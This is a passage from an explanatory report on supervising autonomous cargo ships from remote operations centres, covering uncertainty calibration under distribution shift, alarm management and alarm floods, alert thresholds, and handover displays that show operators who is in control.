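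KnowNo, presented in *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023), is an early application to robots. The researchers gave a kitchen robot ambiguous instructions, such as to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there were two bowls, one metal and one plastic. A language model proposed four actions, the researchers added "an option not listed here", and the model assigned each a probability. KnowNo used 400 calibration cases to decide which actions remained plausible. If only one did, the robot carried it out. Otherwise, it asked a person to choose.

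In the kitchen tests, the robot chose a correct plan in 87% of trials, against a target of 85%. It completed the task in only 76%, because the guarantee covers the choice of action, not its execution. Without help, it completed 51%. It asked for help in 67% of trials, and with a weaker language model, it needed help in 86% to reach the same planning success. That would be far too often for an operator with six ships. *LBAP* (2024), a follow-up, used KnowNo as a baseline and added a check on whether each action was feasible.

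The guarantee also assumes that the person answers correctly and, more importantly, that new cases come from the same distribution as the calibration cases. A ship on a new route may break the second assumption without anyone noticing. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) calibrated a method on vehicles driving straight ahead in nuScenes, a driving dataset, and then tested it on turning vehicles. The predicted regions contained the true position only 66.9% of the time, against a target of 90%. A version that allowed for the change achieved 91.8%, but its regions had a radius of 31 metres instead of 20, and the designers had to specify in advance how large a change to allow for.

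*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven engineering datasets, with a coverage target of 95%. In familiar conditions, the conformal methods covered at least 94.6% of the true values on every dataset. In conditions beyond the training data, including ship speeds above the training range, average coverage fell to between 40% and 75% for the 11 methods that always gave an answer. Ensembles (groups of networks) ranked their errors in the right order but underestimated their size.

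The remaining method, which could decline to answer, did so 85% of the time in the hardest conditions and was usually close to the target when it did answer. A ship using this method would call the operator almost continuously in such conditions, which is inconvenient but correct if the ship has left the conditions its data covers.

### Confident errors inside the stated limits

The hardest errors to detect are those the network makes with high confidence while every outside condition is within its limits. In the runway test, 10.5% of all images led to errors that none of the three monitors detected.

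In *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification*, Dolgov (2026) trained a network on simulated pictures of a spacecraft to estimate its distance and orientation, then tested it on SPEED+, which includes real photographs of a model of the same spacecraft. The distances and orientations were similar in both sets, so a limit based on either would not have raised an alert. Only the appearance differed, because the simulator did not reproduce the bright reflections and hard shadows on metal and foil.

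Conformal prediction calibrated to cover 90% of errors on simulated images met that target on other simulated images. On real photographs, it covered only 21–38% of the rotation errors in diffuse light and 9–15% under a lamp that imitated direct sunlight. Wrong answers had the same stated confidence as correct ones. The network was deliberately simple, and a better one would make smaller errors, but the conformal guarantee is supposed to hold even for bad networks. It failed because the photographs did not resemble the calibration images.

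Two attempted remedies had limited success. Adapting some of the network's internal statistics to the real photographs raised coverage under the lamp only to 11–20%. Adding artificial glare, blur and noise to the training images made the best network more accurate in diffuse light but had no clear effect under the lamp, even though the glare was meant to imitate harsh light. Training on simulated difficulties helps only if they resemble the real ones.

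A better remedy is a comparison that doesn't depend on the network's confidence. ASTM describes checking independent measurements against each other using known models of behaviour. On the cargo ship, software can check whether each vessel the cameras detect also appears on radar, and whether it moves at a speed a vessel could reach. A detection that jumps half a nautical mile in a second is wrong, whatever its confidence score. *Physical AI* reports that combining two detectors found 18% more failures than either alone in simulated and real tests of robots that move around and handle objects.

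The benefit depends on the two sources failing in different situations. Suppose the cameras and the radar each miss 1% of vessels. If their misses are independent, both miss one vessel in 10,000. Now suppose 2% of vessels are small wooden boats, and each sensor misses 40% of these and about 0.2% of everything else. Each still misses about 1% overall, but both miss 0.02 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.32% of vessels, or one in about 310. Two neural networks trained on the same pictures are likely to share even more of their mistakes.

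Where small boats are common, designers can tighten the limits on the ship's speed and its distance from the planned track. They can also measure how often errors get through in service. Most large ships carry AIS, so software can record how far away each one was when the cameras first detected it. A late detection counts as a failure even if no incident followed. Wooden boats often carry no AIS transmitter, so the company has to run trials with boats whose positions it knows.

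## When should an alarm sound, and how many can one person handle?

A ship that monitors itself well can produce far more messages than its operator can handle, since every lost radar echo, uncertain detection and patch of fog could trigger one. The process industries met this problem decades ago, when computer control made alarms almost free to add. Many control systems let engineers set five or more alarm limits on a single measurement, according to Chemical Processing's *Avoid the Domino Effect*. The industry's main rule for deciding which alarms to keep is that each one must require the operator to act.

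The rule appears in ISA-18.2, an American standard, and in its international counterpart, IEC 62682. *Alarm Management*, a guide from the consultancy exida, explains their shared definition. An alarm must reach the operator, so a message for a maintenance technician doesn't count. It must indicate a problem, which excludes a valve closing as planned. And the operator must have a defined response to make promptly. Companies usually use these standards alongside EEMUA 191, a guide from an association of equipment users, now in its fourth edition as EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024). The guide has no mandatory requirements, so a company cannot claim to comply with it, as the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE, 2021) points out.

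The rule is useful for warnings too. A warning that fog is thickening might lead the operator to check the forecast and put off helping another ship. But if a warning wouldn't change what the operator does, it belongs in a log.

### Working through one alarm

Rationalisation is the review in which a team from operations, maintenance, safety and other departments justifies each alarm and records the reasons. The team asks whether the alarm indicates something abnormal, whether it requires action and whether another alarm already covers it. Suppose the cargo ship's route planner fails to find a safe course in the 27-knot encounter. The record might look like this:

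| Item | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Cause | The planner has searched for 90 seconds and found no safe course past the oncoming ship |
| Consequence if nobody acts | The ship enters a fallback state; if that fails too, the ships may collide |
| Action | Choose a manoeuvre outside the AI's permitted limits, or agree on one with the other ship by radio |
| Time available | 517 seconds, of which the operator may need 300 to get ready |
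| Priority | Alarm, because the consequence is severe and there are less than four minutes to spare |

Filling in this table helps the team reject bad alarms. If the best action the team can list is "monitor the situation", the signal is not an alarm. If only 200 seconds were available, an operator who needs 300 could not respond in time, and the ship would need an automatic response instead.

The same encounter could also set off alerts for a vessel within six miles, a predicted close approach and a departure from the planned track. The team should keep only one of these, since they are all about the same situation.

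An alarm's priority may also depend on what the ship is doing. Losing one of two radars on an empty sea leaves plenty of time to respond, but in the 27-knot encounter it cuts the five-minute operator's margin from 307 seconds to 40. The alert could therefore be a warning in the first case and an alarm in the second. *Lessons in alarm management for well operations* (2024), from the oil and gas producers' association IOGP, proposes alarms that depend on the operating state for drilling rigs.

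### How many alarms are too many?

IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) collects the usual targets for one operator's console:

| Measure | Target | Poor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average number of alarms in ten minutes | about 1 | more than 2 |
| Highest number in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | more than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | under 1% | more than 2.5% |
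| Alarms by priority | 80% low, 15% medium, 5% high | |

An alarm flood starts when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when fewer than five arrive in ten minutes. The target for the average alarm rate assumes that an operator takes about ten minutes to assess a problem, correct it and see the process respond.

These targets are for large plants with central control rooms, and the Safety Centre expects other industries to adjust them. If each alarm at a remote operations centre (ROC) takes 15 minutes to handle, one alarm every ten minutes creates 90 minutes of work an hour. In the earlier example of six ships, the operator got one call every 100 minutes on average, and about one call in ten was still too late. So an ROC whose alarms usually lead to a takeover needs a target at least ten times stricter than a refinery's.

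The standard example of an alarm flood is the explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a report by Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, describes how an electrical storm upset the plant that morning. Pumps kept pushing flammable liquid into a vessel whose only normal outlet was through a valve that was shut, although the control system showed it as open. The liquid overflowed into the flare system, which was not designed for it. A pipe failed, about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped, and the resulting cloud exploded about five hours after the trouble began.

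The control screens gave no overview of the process, and HSE concluded that the excessive number of alarms had made the operators' response less effective. According to its information sheet *Better Alarm Handling*, two operators faced 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes, or one every 2.4 seconds. Operators acknowledging alarms at that rate have little chance to notice that liquid is entering a vessel but not leaving it.

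Alarm floods also occur on ships. *Alarm Management in the Maritime Industry* (Schliemann-Haug, Hemmingsen and Kloch, 2025) reports alarm counts from the bridges of two cruise ships that complied with IMO's standard for Bridge Alert Management. During a night passage through the Strait of Gibraltar, 163 alarms sounded in 2 hours and 41 minutes. That is about ten every ten minutes, the most a refinery operator should get at the worst moment. The officers described the passage as quiet and, when asked afterwards, guessed that there had been 50 to 70 alarms.

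The engine rooms were worse. None of the 11 ships with usable records met the target of ten alarms in the worst ten minutes. Their counts ranged from 21 to 4,691. The researchers had deliberately chosen ships with good safety records, so the rest of the fleet may do no better.

Maritime pilots, who board ships to guide them through difficult waters, report much the same. In the International Maritime Pilots' Association's *Results of a Survey on Bridge Alert Management* (2026), 89% of 632 respondents regarded more than 70% of bridge alerts as unnecessary, and 72% said that crews silenced more than 70% without taking any action. The survey recorded impressions rather than counting alerts, and pilots with strong feelings about alarms were probably more likely to answer. One captain wrote to Schliemann-Haug and colleagues that, on approach to a pier, an alarm for leaving the planned corridor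 sounded every 10 to 15 seconds on 12 screens, slightly out of step. The helmsman couldn't always hear orders, and the captain had in the past put tape over the speakers.

Much of this is fairly easy to fix, because a few faults usually cause a large share of the alarms. On one cruise ship, the ten most frequent alarms produced almost half of all engine-room alarms over six months. A researcher and the engineers dealt with six of these in seven days, and the owner later dealt with the rest. One remedy was to top up a tank. In another case, two valves were the wrong way round, so their controllers did the opposite of what the designers intended and set off low-temperature alarms. Lowering the alarm limit could have silenced these alarms without correcting the valves.

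### Choosing a threshold

Unnecessary alarms about traffic are harder to eliminate because the detector often can't reliably distinguish hazards from safe situations. Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar, describes the resulting trade-off. The monitor gives each situation a score and sounds an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Hazards tend to score higher than safe situations, but the two ranges overlap, so any threshold will miss some hazards or cause some false alarms. Lowering the threshold catches more hazards but causes more false alarms. Only better information can reduce both misses and false alarms at once.

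Rare hazards make the choice much harder. Suppose that a hazard is present in 1 of every 1,000 intervals, and that a detector catches 99% of hazards and gives a false alarm in 1% of safe intervals. In 100,000 intervals there are 100 hazards, of which it catches 99. There are also 99,900 safe intervals, which produce 999 false alarms. The share of alarms that are real is

99 / (99 + 999) = 9%

The detector is right in 99% of intervals, yet ten of every eleven alarms are false.

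If the intervals are one minute long, six ships go through 8,640 of them a day. The following table shows what happens when the designers raise the threshold, assuming that the scores for hazards and for safe intervals form two bell curves of equal width:

| False alarms in safe intervals | Hazards caught | Alarms per day | Share that are real | Missed hazards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 99% | 95 | 9% | one every 12 days |
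| 0.1% | 94% | 17 | 49% | one every 2 days |
| 0.01% | 82% | 8 | 89% | three every 2 days |

According to the theory, the best threshold depends on the costs of the two errors. The alarm should sound when

P(score | hazard) / P(score | safe) > [P(safe) / P(hazard)] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

With these numbers, the 1% row is best if missing a hazard is about 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the 0.1% row if it is about 30 times as bad, and the 0.01% row if it is 1.5 times as bad. A collision is easily 1,000 times as bad as interrupting someone, so in theory the 1% row seems best, even though 91% of its alarms are false.

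But this assumes that each false alarm does the same harm, however many there are. At 15 minutes each, 95 alarms would take up 23.7 hours of the day, so nearly every real alarm would have to wait behind false ones. Yet the alarms would come about 15 minutes apart, which would meet the refinery target for the average. An operator could dismiss many of them faster, but only by getting into the habit of dismissing alarms.

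Improving the information behind the alarm is better. If a second check were equally accurate and its errors were independent of the first's, requiring both to agree would make 91% of alarms real and still catch 98% of hazards. Cameras and radar both tend to miss small wooden boats, so their errors are not independent in that case. Designers can also make the alarm wait until the signal has lasted a few seconds, which removes brief false alarms but leaves the operator less time to respond.

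### What false alarms do to operators

Human-factors researchers distinguish compliance with an alarm system, which means acting when it sounds, from reliance on it, which means getting on with other work when it is silent. An operator supervising six ships has stopped complying if they ignore a collision alarm, and has stopped relying if they keep checking every ship in case the system has missed something.

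In *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, Dixon and Wickens (2006) had people fly a simulated drone, search for targets and watch for system failures with the help of an imperfect alarm. When the system gave many false alarms, people responded to it less readily (lower compliance). When it missed many failures, they watched the gauges themselves (lower reliance) and did worse at their other tasks. A follow-up by Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007), *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, found that false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, so they hurt performance more overall than misses did.

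Wickens and Dixon (2007) also combined 20 earlier studies and estimated that an alerting aid less than about 70% reliable was worse than having no aid. This figure is easy to misuse where failures are rare. The detector in the base-rate example is 99% reliable by the same measure, but most of its alarms are false. Failures are much more common in laboratory experiments than at sea, because an experiment with one failure a month would take too long to run.

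Field data from air traffic control are more encouraging. In *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined about 500 alerts of possible conflicts between aircraft at five American control centres. Nearly half were false. Centres with more false alerts also had more alerts that nobody responded to, but the researchers found no sign that controllers there ignored real conflicts or responded to them later. Controllers had often begun to separate the aircraft before the alert.

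The controllers could do this because they were already watching the traffic, so an alert mostly confirmed or contradicted what they thought. An ROC operator who has been busy with another ship hasn't been following the situation and must either trust the alarm or spend time checking it. The air traffic result is therefore a better argument for giving operators a quick way to check alarms than for tolerating false ones.

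At worst, operators respond to false alarms by switching the system off. Before the 2018 blowout at the Pryor Trust gas well in Oklahoma, both the day and night drillers had turned off the entire alarm system. IOGP thinks they probably did so because of non-critical alarms, many of which would have sounded in the 14 hours before the blowout. The alarm system barely accounted for the difference between drilling and pulling the pipe out of the well, so normal work kept setting off alarms.

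### Sepsis alerts in hospitals

Hospitals have tested alerts from opaque models on a larger scale than shipping has. Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is a natural target for these alerts because early treatment saves lives. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested a model from Epic, a large supplier of medical records software, on about 38,000 hospital stays in Michigan. The model raised an alert in 18% of the stays but caught only a third of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

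Some of its apparent success also came too late to be useful. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran and colleagues, 2024) tested how often the Epic model gave a patient who developed sepsis a higher score than one who didn't. It did so 62% of the time when the test used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. The figure was 53%, barely better than chance, when the test used only scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, which suggests that the doctor already suspected an infection. An ROC could test its own alarms the same way, by leaving out those that sounded after an operator had started to respond.

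Later systems have done better. Epic revised its model in 2022. Adams, Henry and colleagues (2022) studied TREWS, a learned system in five American hospitals, and found that mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among sepsis patients when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. Patients whose doctors responded quickly may have differed in other ways, so part of the difference may not be due to the alert. In a companion study, clinicians evaluated 89% of the alerts and confirmed 38% of those. Boussina and colleagues (2024) reported 1.9 percentage points lower mortality after two emergency departments in San Diego introduced COMPOSER, which can withhold a score for patients too unlike its training data. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes at the hospitals may have contributed.

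The best-controlled evidence comes from a simple rule-based sepsis alert, not an AI system. Arabi and colleagues (2024) randomised the order in which 45 hospital wards in Saudi Arabia switched on the alert, and deaths in hospital within 90 days fell by about 15% in relative terms. This suggests that responding well to an alert matters at least as much as having a sophisticated detector.

### Grading by likelihood and urgency

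An alert can state how likely the hazard is, so that the operator doesn't have to treat every alert alike. In *Likelihood Alarm Displays*, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) gave people a tracking task and a second task with an alarm that showed the likelihood of a signal by colour or synthetic speech. The graded alarms helped people divide their attention between the tasks and did not necessarily add to their workload. In a similar comparison, *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, Wiczorek and Manzey (2014) found that people trusted graded alarms more than on-off ones, complied with them more and did better at both tasks. They did best when they could also check the raw data.

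Grading doesn't make the detector more accurate. Suppose the ROC uses the strictest threshold in the table for alarms and sends everything between that and the loosest threshold as warnings. The operator then gets eight alarms a day, 89% of them real, which is a great improvement, but also gets 87 warnings, of which only about one in 60 is real. Any operator would learn to ignore the warnings, yet they still include about three real hazards every two days. The warnings therefore need a very quick check, such as a glance at the camera and radar pictures side by side, and should become alarms if the evidence grows stronger.

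Urgency is separate from likelihood. A spare pump that has certainly failed may be able to wait until tomorrow, while a collision in eight minutes may be only 30% likely. IMO's four priorities grade urgency and severity but not likelihood, so an ROC that also wants to show likelihood has to put it in the message.

### When the alarm stops

Operators also draw conclusions from silence, and on Air France flight 447 the silence was misleading. After the automation handed over control, the aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, then stopped while the aircraft was still stalled. According to the final report (2012) of the BEA, the French accident investigation agency, the warning depended on angle-of-attack measurements, which the software treated as invalid when the measured speed was below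 60 knots.

When a pilot lowered the nose, which is how to recover from a stall, the measured speed rose above 60 knots and the stall warning came back. It stopped when the nose went up again. The crew never mentioned the warning aloud, so nobody knows how much this influenced them, but a pilot who took the silence as a sign of success would have learned to raise the nose, the opposite of what recovery required.

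The software was silent both when there was no stall and when it could not determine whether there was one. The cargo ship's collision monitor could make the same mistake by dropping an alarm because the radar had lost the other vessel. It should instead keep the alarm active and display that the track is lost until it has positive evidence that the other vessel is clear.

Silence has even more possible causes on shore: nothing is wrong, the monitor has crashed, the link has failed, or somebody has turned the sound off. On one of the cruise ships, crews silenced many engine-room alarms without acknowledging them. A silenced alarm did not sound again if the measurement returned to normal and then crossed its limit a second time.

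A common safeguard is a heartbeat, a regular signal that shows the monitor is still running. But sounding an alarm for every missed beat can add to the flood of alarms. The most frequent alarm in the cruise-ship project was a heartbeat alarm from the ballast water treatment system, which went off 56,058 times in six months, or about 300 times a day. It would be better to show continuously how long ago each ship last reported and sound an alert only when the gap is long enough to require action.

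### Bridge Alert Management and chapter 13 of the MASS Code

Chapter 13 of the MASS Code covers alerts and builds on the 2010 standard for Bridge Alert Management. Besides the four priorities, IMO divides alerts there into three categories, according to where someone can deal with them:

| Category | Meaning | Example on the cargo ship |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | The operator needs the information at a particular station to evaluate the alert | Danger of collision |
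| B | The central alert panel can show everything the operator needs | One of two radars has failed |
| C | Nobody can acknowledge the alert on the bridge, but the bridge needs to know its status | Low oil pressure in an engine |

The categories stop an officer from clearing a collision alarm on a list without looking at the traffic. The MASS Code applies the same idea to shore centres, where the sound of an alarm should lead the operator to the station that handles the relevant function.

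Under the 2010 standard, a warning that nobody acknowledges should repeat or become an alarm within five minutes. Five minutes is too long for the 27-knot encounter. If the first alert were a warning that became an alarm after five minutes, only 307 of the original 607 seconds would remain, leaving an operator who needs 300 seconds a margin of seven. The standard allows a shorter interval, so designers should calculate one from the response deadline.

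Operators should also have to acknowledge alarms and warnings one at a time. This works when there are few alarms, because operators look at each one, but it works badly when many sound at once. Engineers on one ship with a similar restriction told Schliemann-Haug and colleagues that two of them had to stop all other work to acknowledge alarms, mainly to silence the noise so they could think.

In Chapter 13, IMO sets out three principles that bear directly on overload. Each situation should trigger no more than one alert where practicable, and there should be as few alerts as possible, especially at high priority. Each alert should also give the operator enough information to understand the consequences and choose an action. "No safe course past ship ahead; choose a manoeuvre within 8 minutes" would probably meet this last principle, but "Navigation system fault" would not.

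The chapter also gives examples of alerts specific to autonomous ships, such as those for a ship entering a fallback state, a ship that has left its operational envelope (OE) but cannot enter a fallback state, the loss of redundant equipment, a critical system about to exceed its operational design domain (ODD), and a power or communication failure in the ROC itself. The ship that cannot enter a fallback state is the most serious case, because the operator may be the only protection left.

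Some provisions would affect the six-ship desk. A station showing alerts for several ships should group them by ship and be able to pass a ship's alerts to another station. In an emergency, dedicated operators should be able to take control of the affected ship until the emergency ends, so someone else would have to take the other five. An abnormal situation that concerns more than one ship should count as an alarm. This is sensible for a fog bank or a faulty software update, though one alarm for the whole group would be better than six.

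The chapter has no numerical limits on alarms, and the cruise ships show that a bridge can comply with the 2010 standard and still be overloaded. The standard may change. IMPA (2026) reports that an IMO sub-committee working on engine-room alarms rejected the 2010 approach and concluded that a better one was needed, though the pilots have been campaigning for a new approach. The trade outlet Riviera reports that marine engineers want a separate engine-room standard modelled on IEC 62682. The shipmasters' federation plans to submit a paper on bridge alerts to IMO in 2027, according to IFSMA's *Excessive Bridge Alarms Survey*. An ROC that opens before then will have to set its own limits, and can start by recording how many alarms each operator gets, how many need action and how long each takes to handle.

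## What should the display show when control is handed over?

The first screen should show what the operator needs for the first decision. When an alarm sounds, an operator monitoring six ships may not have looked at the ship concerned for half an hour. Having to search through radar, chart and camera screens to find out what is happening uses up their response time.

### Porathe's display for getting into the loop

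Porathe has sketched a handover screen, the "quickly getting into the loop" display, which opens automatically when a ship sends a request for help. It has a standard layout, so operators can learn in training where to look.

The table applies it to the earlier encounter, in which two ships close at 27 knots, but adds some fishing boats to starboard. The AI must stay within one nautical mile of the planned track, and its planner has stopped after 90 seconds without finding a plan.

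| Element | On the cargo ship |
| --- | --- |
| Kind of situation | Icon of a ship seen from ahead: risk of collision |
| Time remaining | 8:37, as a number and a shrinking dial |
| Surroundings | Daylight, good visibility, north-westerly wind of 15 knots |
| What the automation will do if nobody intervenes | "No safe course within 1 mile of track. Will stop ship at 0:00" |
| Alternatives | "Turn 50° to starboard, 1.7 miles off track", and others, one click each |
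| Manual control | A button on a joystick |

The icon shows the other vessel's type, size and angle, as an officer on the bridge would see it. Other icons stand for problems such as a mechanical failure, and the colour of the screen's border shows the alert's priority. Visibility matters because ships that cannot see each other in fog follow a separate COLREG rule instead of the usual duties to give way or hold course. Porathe would add a map or camera view, turned so that left on the screen matches left on the ship.

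Porathe drew an example of how to show alternative manoeuvres for a small passenger ferry. A solid green line marks the manoeuvre the automation has chosen, dashed green lines mark others that comply with the COLREGs, and yellow and red lines mark those that do not. It is sensible to include the non-compliant manoeuvres because the other ship may agree to one by radio.

Manual control is the last resort because remote operators may be out of practice at steering. Porathe thinks it may be safer for them to enter a heading and speed, or drag points on the planned route. The automation should never hand the ship to an unprepared operator, so it always has a plan that it will carry out if nobody responds.

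That makes the countdown less demanding, but it can make the operator's veto nearly useless. In one of Porathe's examples, a vessel that should give way hasn't done so, and the ship will turn by itself in 36 seconds. An operator who has been busy with another ship would be too late to veto the turn. Either the display should open earlier, or the designers should treat the turn as a decision the automation makes alone.

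The display is a concept sketch. Porathe developed the first version at a desk during the pandemic, without consulting any users, and left testing for later. More fundamentally, as Porathe points out, the display works only if the automation has classified the situation correctly. If the automation fails to detect a problem, no display opens, and if it misclassifies one, the operator loses time reading irrelevant information.

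### Ecological interface design

A display that shows what the operator can do depends less on the automation's diagnosis. Vicente and Rasmussen (1992), in *Ecological Interface Design*, developed this approach for process plants. Designers had usually chosen a set of events and worked out what information each required, which left out events that nobody anticipated. But a working plant always obeys certain constraints. For example, the liquid entering a vessel must either leave it or accumulate. A display that shows these constraints can help an operator see that something is wrong before anyone has identified the fault.

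To find the constraints, designers describe the plant at several levels, from its purpose down to the location of its parts. For anything in the plant, the level above shows why it is there and the level below shows how it works. The display should also let operators handle routine tasks by recognition while still allowing them to reason through an unfamiliar problem.

van Paassen, Borst and colleagues (2018), in *Ecological Interface Design for Vehicle Locomotion Control*, connect the version for vehicles to the psychologist James Gibson's "field of safe travel", the space into which a driver can safely steer. For a ship, this becomes a diagram of headings and speeds, with shading over those that would bring it too close to another vessel.

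Suppose the operator wants to pass at least a distance R from the oncoming ship, which is a distance d away and holds its course. If the cargo ship could turn instantly, it would have to turn by at least

θ = arcsin(R / d) + arcsin((15 / 12) × R / d)

where 15 and 12 are the ships' speeds in knots. When the alarm sounds, they are 4.9 nautical miles apart. To pass at 1 nautical mile, the cargo ship must turn at least 27 degrees, so the display shades smaller turns. If the fishing boats block headings up to 45 degrees to starboard, the operator can see that a 50-degree turn is open. That turn would take the ship 1.7 nautical miles off its track, which is why the AI could not choose it. The operator can see all this without knowing how the planner searches for a course.

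The display has to update as the encounter develops. Five minutes later, the ships are 2.6 nautical miles apart and the minimum turn is 51 degrees, so a 50-degree turn is no longer enough. The diagram can also correct a mistaken intuition. Slowing to 6 knots at the time of the alarm would raise the minimum turn from 27 degrees to 43, even though it may seem cautious.

*Using Augmented Reality to Improve Collision Avoidance and Resolution* describes a ship display built on the same idea. Its designers expect it to reduce close encounters and collisions.

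### What the experiments found

The most relevant comparison comes from cars. In *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, Eriksson, Stanton and colleagues had 25 people play a tablet game in a simulated self-driving car until the seat vibrated and they had to take over. A slow vehicle was 12 seconds ahead. Depending on the traffic behind, the driver should either change lanes immediately or brake and wait. Each person tried four displays:

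| Display | Correct when braking was needed | Correct when the lane was free |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vibration only | 77% | 96% |
| Sphere around the slow vehicle | 79% | 87% |
| Green carpet over a free lane, or a red barrier | 85% | 100% |
| Arrow showing what to do | 84% | 100% |

The carpet shows where the driver can go, much as an ecological display would, while the arrow recommends an action. They worked about equally well. Drivers took about two seconds to put a hand on the wheel with every display, but when the lane was free, the median time to change lanes fell from 7.0 seconds with vibration alone to 5.5 with either the carpet or the arrow.

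Highlighting the hazard was less successful. With the sphere, drivers braked unnecessarily in a third of the free-lane cases, compared with 12% with vibration alone. So a flashing circle around the oncoming ship is probably not enough to help an operator choose a manoeuvre. (These drivers took over about every 110 seconds and always received correct information, both of which are unlike a real ROC.)

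In process control, Burns (2000) found that operators noticed a failed sensor fastest when related readings were less integrated on the display, but diagnosed the failure fastest and most accurately when the readings were most integrated. After an alarm, diagnosis is usually more urgent than detection.

A faulty sensor can also make an ecological display misleading. In one air traffic experiment, 16 people who had never worked as controllers supervised simulated aircraft on a display that shaded unsafe headings and speeds. In some scenarios, an aircraft's reported position lagged 7.5 nautical miles behind its radar position, so the shading was in the wrong place and could leave a gap that falsely looked safe. Half the participants could click on a shaded area to highlight the aircraft responsible. In complex traffic, significantly more of them diagnosed the fault than participants without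 this feature. On the cargo ship, linking shaded areas to vessels in a similar way would help an operator notice a shaded area that matches no vessel on radar, or a vessel on radar with no shaded area.

*Beyond Ecological Interface Design*, by researchers who have worked on such displays, also acknowledges that the shading becomes cluttered in dense traffic and that people need training to interpret it. This training may not help much when the display is missing. In *Ecological Approach to Train Air Traffic Control*, students who had learned on an ecological display did not perform significantly better on a conventional radar display than students who had received ordinary instruction.

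Van Paassen and colleagues add that existing designs mostly cover one time span. A diagram of the next ten minutes won't show that a detour will make the ship miss the tide at its next port. They also expect that new displays will at first have to supplement standard instruments, because training and certification depend on those instruments. An ROC that aims to reduce the number of screens an operator watches could therefore end up adding one.

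### Asking at the right level and the right time

If a problem is less urgent, the automation can time its request for help. The Reduced Autonomy Workspace, a design approach for air traffic control, describes how. The human mainly sets goals and weighs them against each other, while the automation handles individual aircraft. When the automation reaches the limit of what it may decide, it translates the problem to the level at which the human is working.

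Suppose two aircraft are on conflicting paths. The shortest solution is a slight right turn, but it would take one of them closer to the neighbouring sector than the rules allow. A left turn is also safe but takes longer. If the display shows only "turn right", the controller has to work out why the decision was handed over. A better display would show that a shorter route is available if the neighbouring controller agrees to an exception, which the controller can settle without studying the geometry.

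The timing depends on three moments:

1. the earliest time at which the prediction is reliable enough to ask;
2. the latest time that still leaves the controller a fixed period to think;
3. the time by which the automation needs an answer.

The automation prompts the controller between the first two, when they seem least busy. If there is no good moment, it takes the left turn without prompting.

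The cargo ship might save an hour by leaving its permitted corridor to pass north of a fishing fleet. If it needs an answer by 14:30 and the operator gets ten minutes to think, its AI system could send the operator a request at any time between 14:00 and 14:20. If the operator is handling another ship for that whole period, the cargo ship takes the longer route inside its corridor.

The approach is only for questions where silence reduces efficiency but not safety. It also assumes that software can tell how busy a person is. Its designers analysed a scripted scenario but didn't test controllers' performance. A collision alarm can't wait for a quiet moment, but its wording can match the operator's level. For someone who has been supervising voyages, the display should first show "Cannot pass oncoming ship without leaving corridor". It can show the headings next, since the operator is about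 to choose one.

### One or two minutes to intervene

An experiment with ship's officers tested a simpler arrangement, in which the automation notifies the operator and then waits before acting. Seven officers each went through eight scenarios in a full-mission bridge simulator, all taken from real traffic at a Norwegian ferry crossing. When the system detected a difficult encounter, an officer came to the bridge and saw the proposed manoeuvre on a chart next to the original route. The system started the manoeuvre after one to two minutes unless the officer intervened. The window was a compromise, because an earlier notification would give more time but be less accurate.

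Three experts had judged beforehand that four of the eight scenarios required intervention. The officers did well in simple traffic but much worse in complex traffic. Overall, they missed necessary interventions as often as they made unnecessary ones. One officer intervened in seven scenarios and another in only two, so the second must have missed at least two necessary interventions.

In one complicated scenario, five of the seven officers intervened although the experts thought the system's plan was acceptable. Two of these interventions led to close encounters, which the officers didn't notice. Afterwards, they believed they had understood the situation.

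Officers who said they understood the system's reasoning were no more accurate than the others. With seven people, this is weak evidence, but it suggests that an ROC shouldn't evaluate a display by asking operators whether it makes sense to them.

The officers made some of the unnecessary interventions because they agreed with the manoeuvre but wanted to start it sooner, and taking over was the only way to do so. Porathe's display includes a button to carry out the proposed action immediately, which would have let them start early without taking manual control.

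### Showing who is in control

When the operator clicks on the 50-degree turn in Porathe's design, the AI changes its plan but keeps steering. Pressing the joystick button suspends the AI. If a fishing boat then turns into the ship's path, the AI may avoid it after a click, but after a button press avoiding it is up to the operator. An operator who has only clicked on the turn may think they have taken over. Human-factors researchers call this kind of mistake about which mode a system is in "mode confusion".

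In 1995, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground near Nantucket after its GPS receiver lost the signal from its antenna. The receiver had switched to estimating the position from the ship's course and speed. Small letters on its screen were almost the only sign of the change, and the officers did not notice for more than a day.

A person can also change the mode by accident. In the simulated car that Eriksson and colleagues used, the automation switched off if the driver pressed the brake pedal more than a quarter of the way, but stayed on if they pressed it less. A small icon on the dashboard showed whether it was on. A driver who braked lightly in an emergency could easily assume they had taken over completely.

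Under the MASS Code, both ends should show which location has control, but this is not enough because the remote operations centre may have control while the AI is steering. The cargo ship's display should therefore have a permanent line, always in the same place, that shows separately whether the operator or the AI is handling steering, speed and collision avoidance. Before a change, it should show what will happen and when, for example "AI steering; will stop ship in 2:10". After a takeover, it might read "You are steering. AI will not avoid other vessels". A sound should accompany any change the operator did not request.

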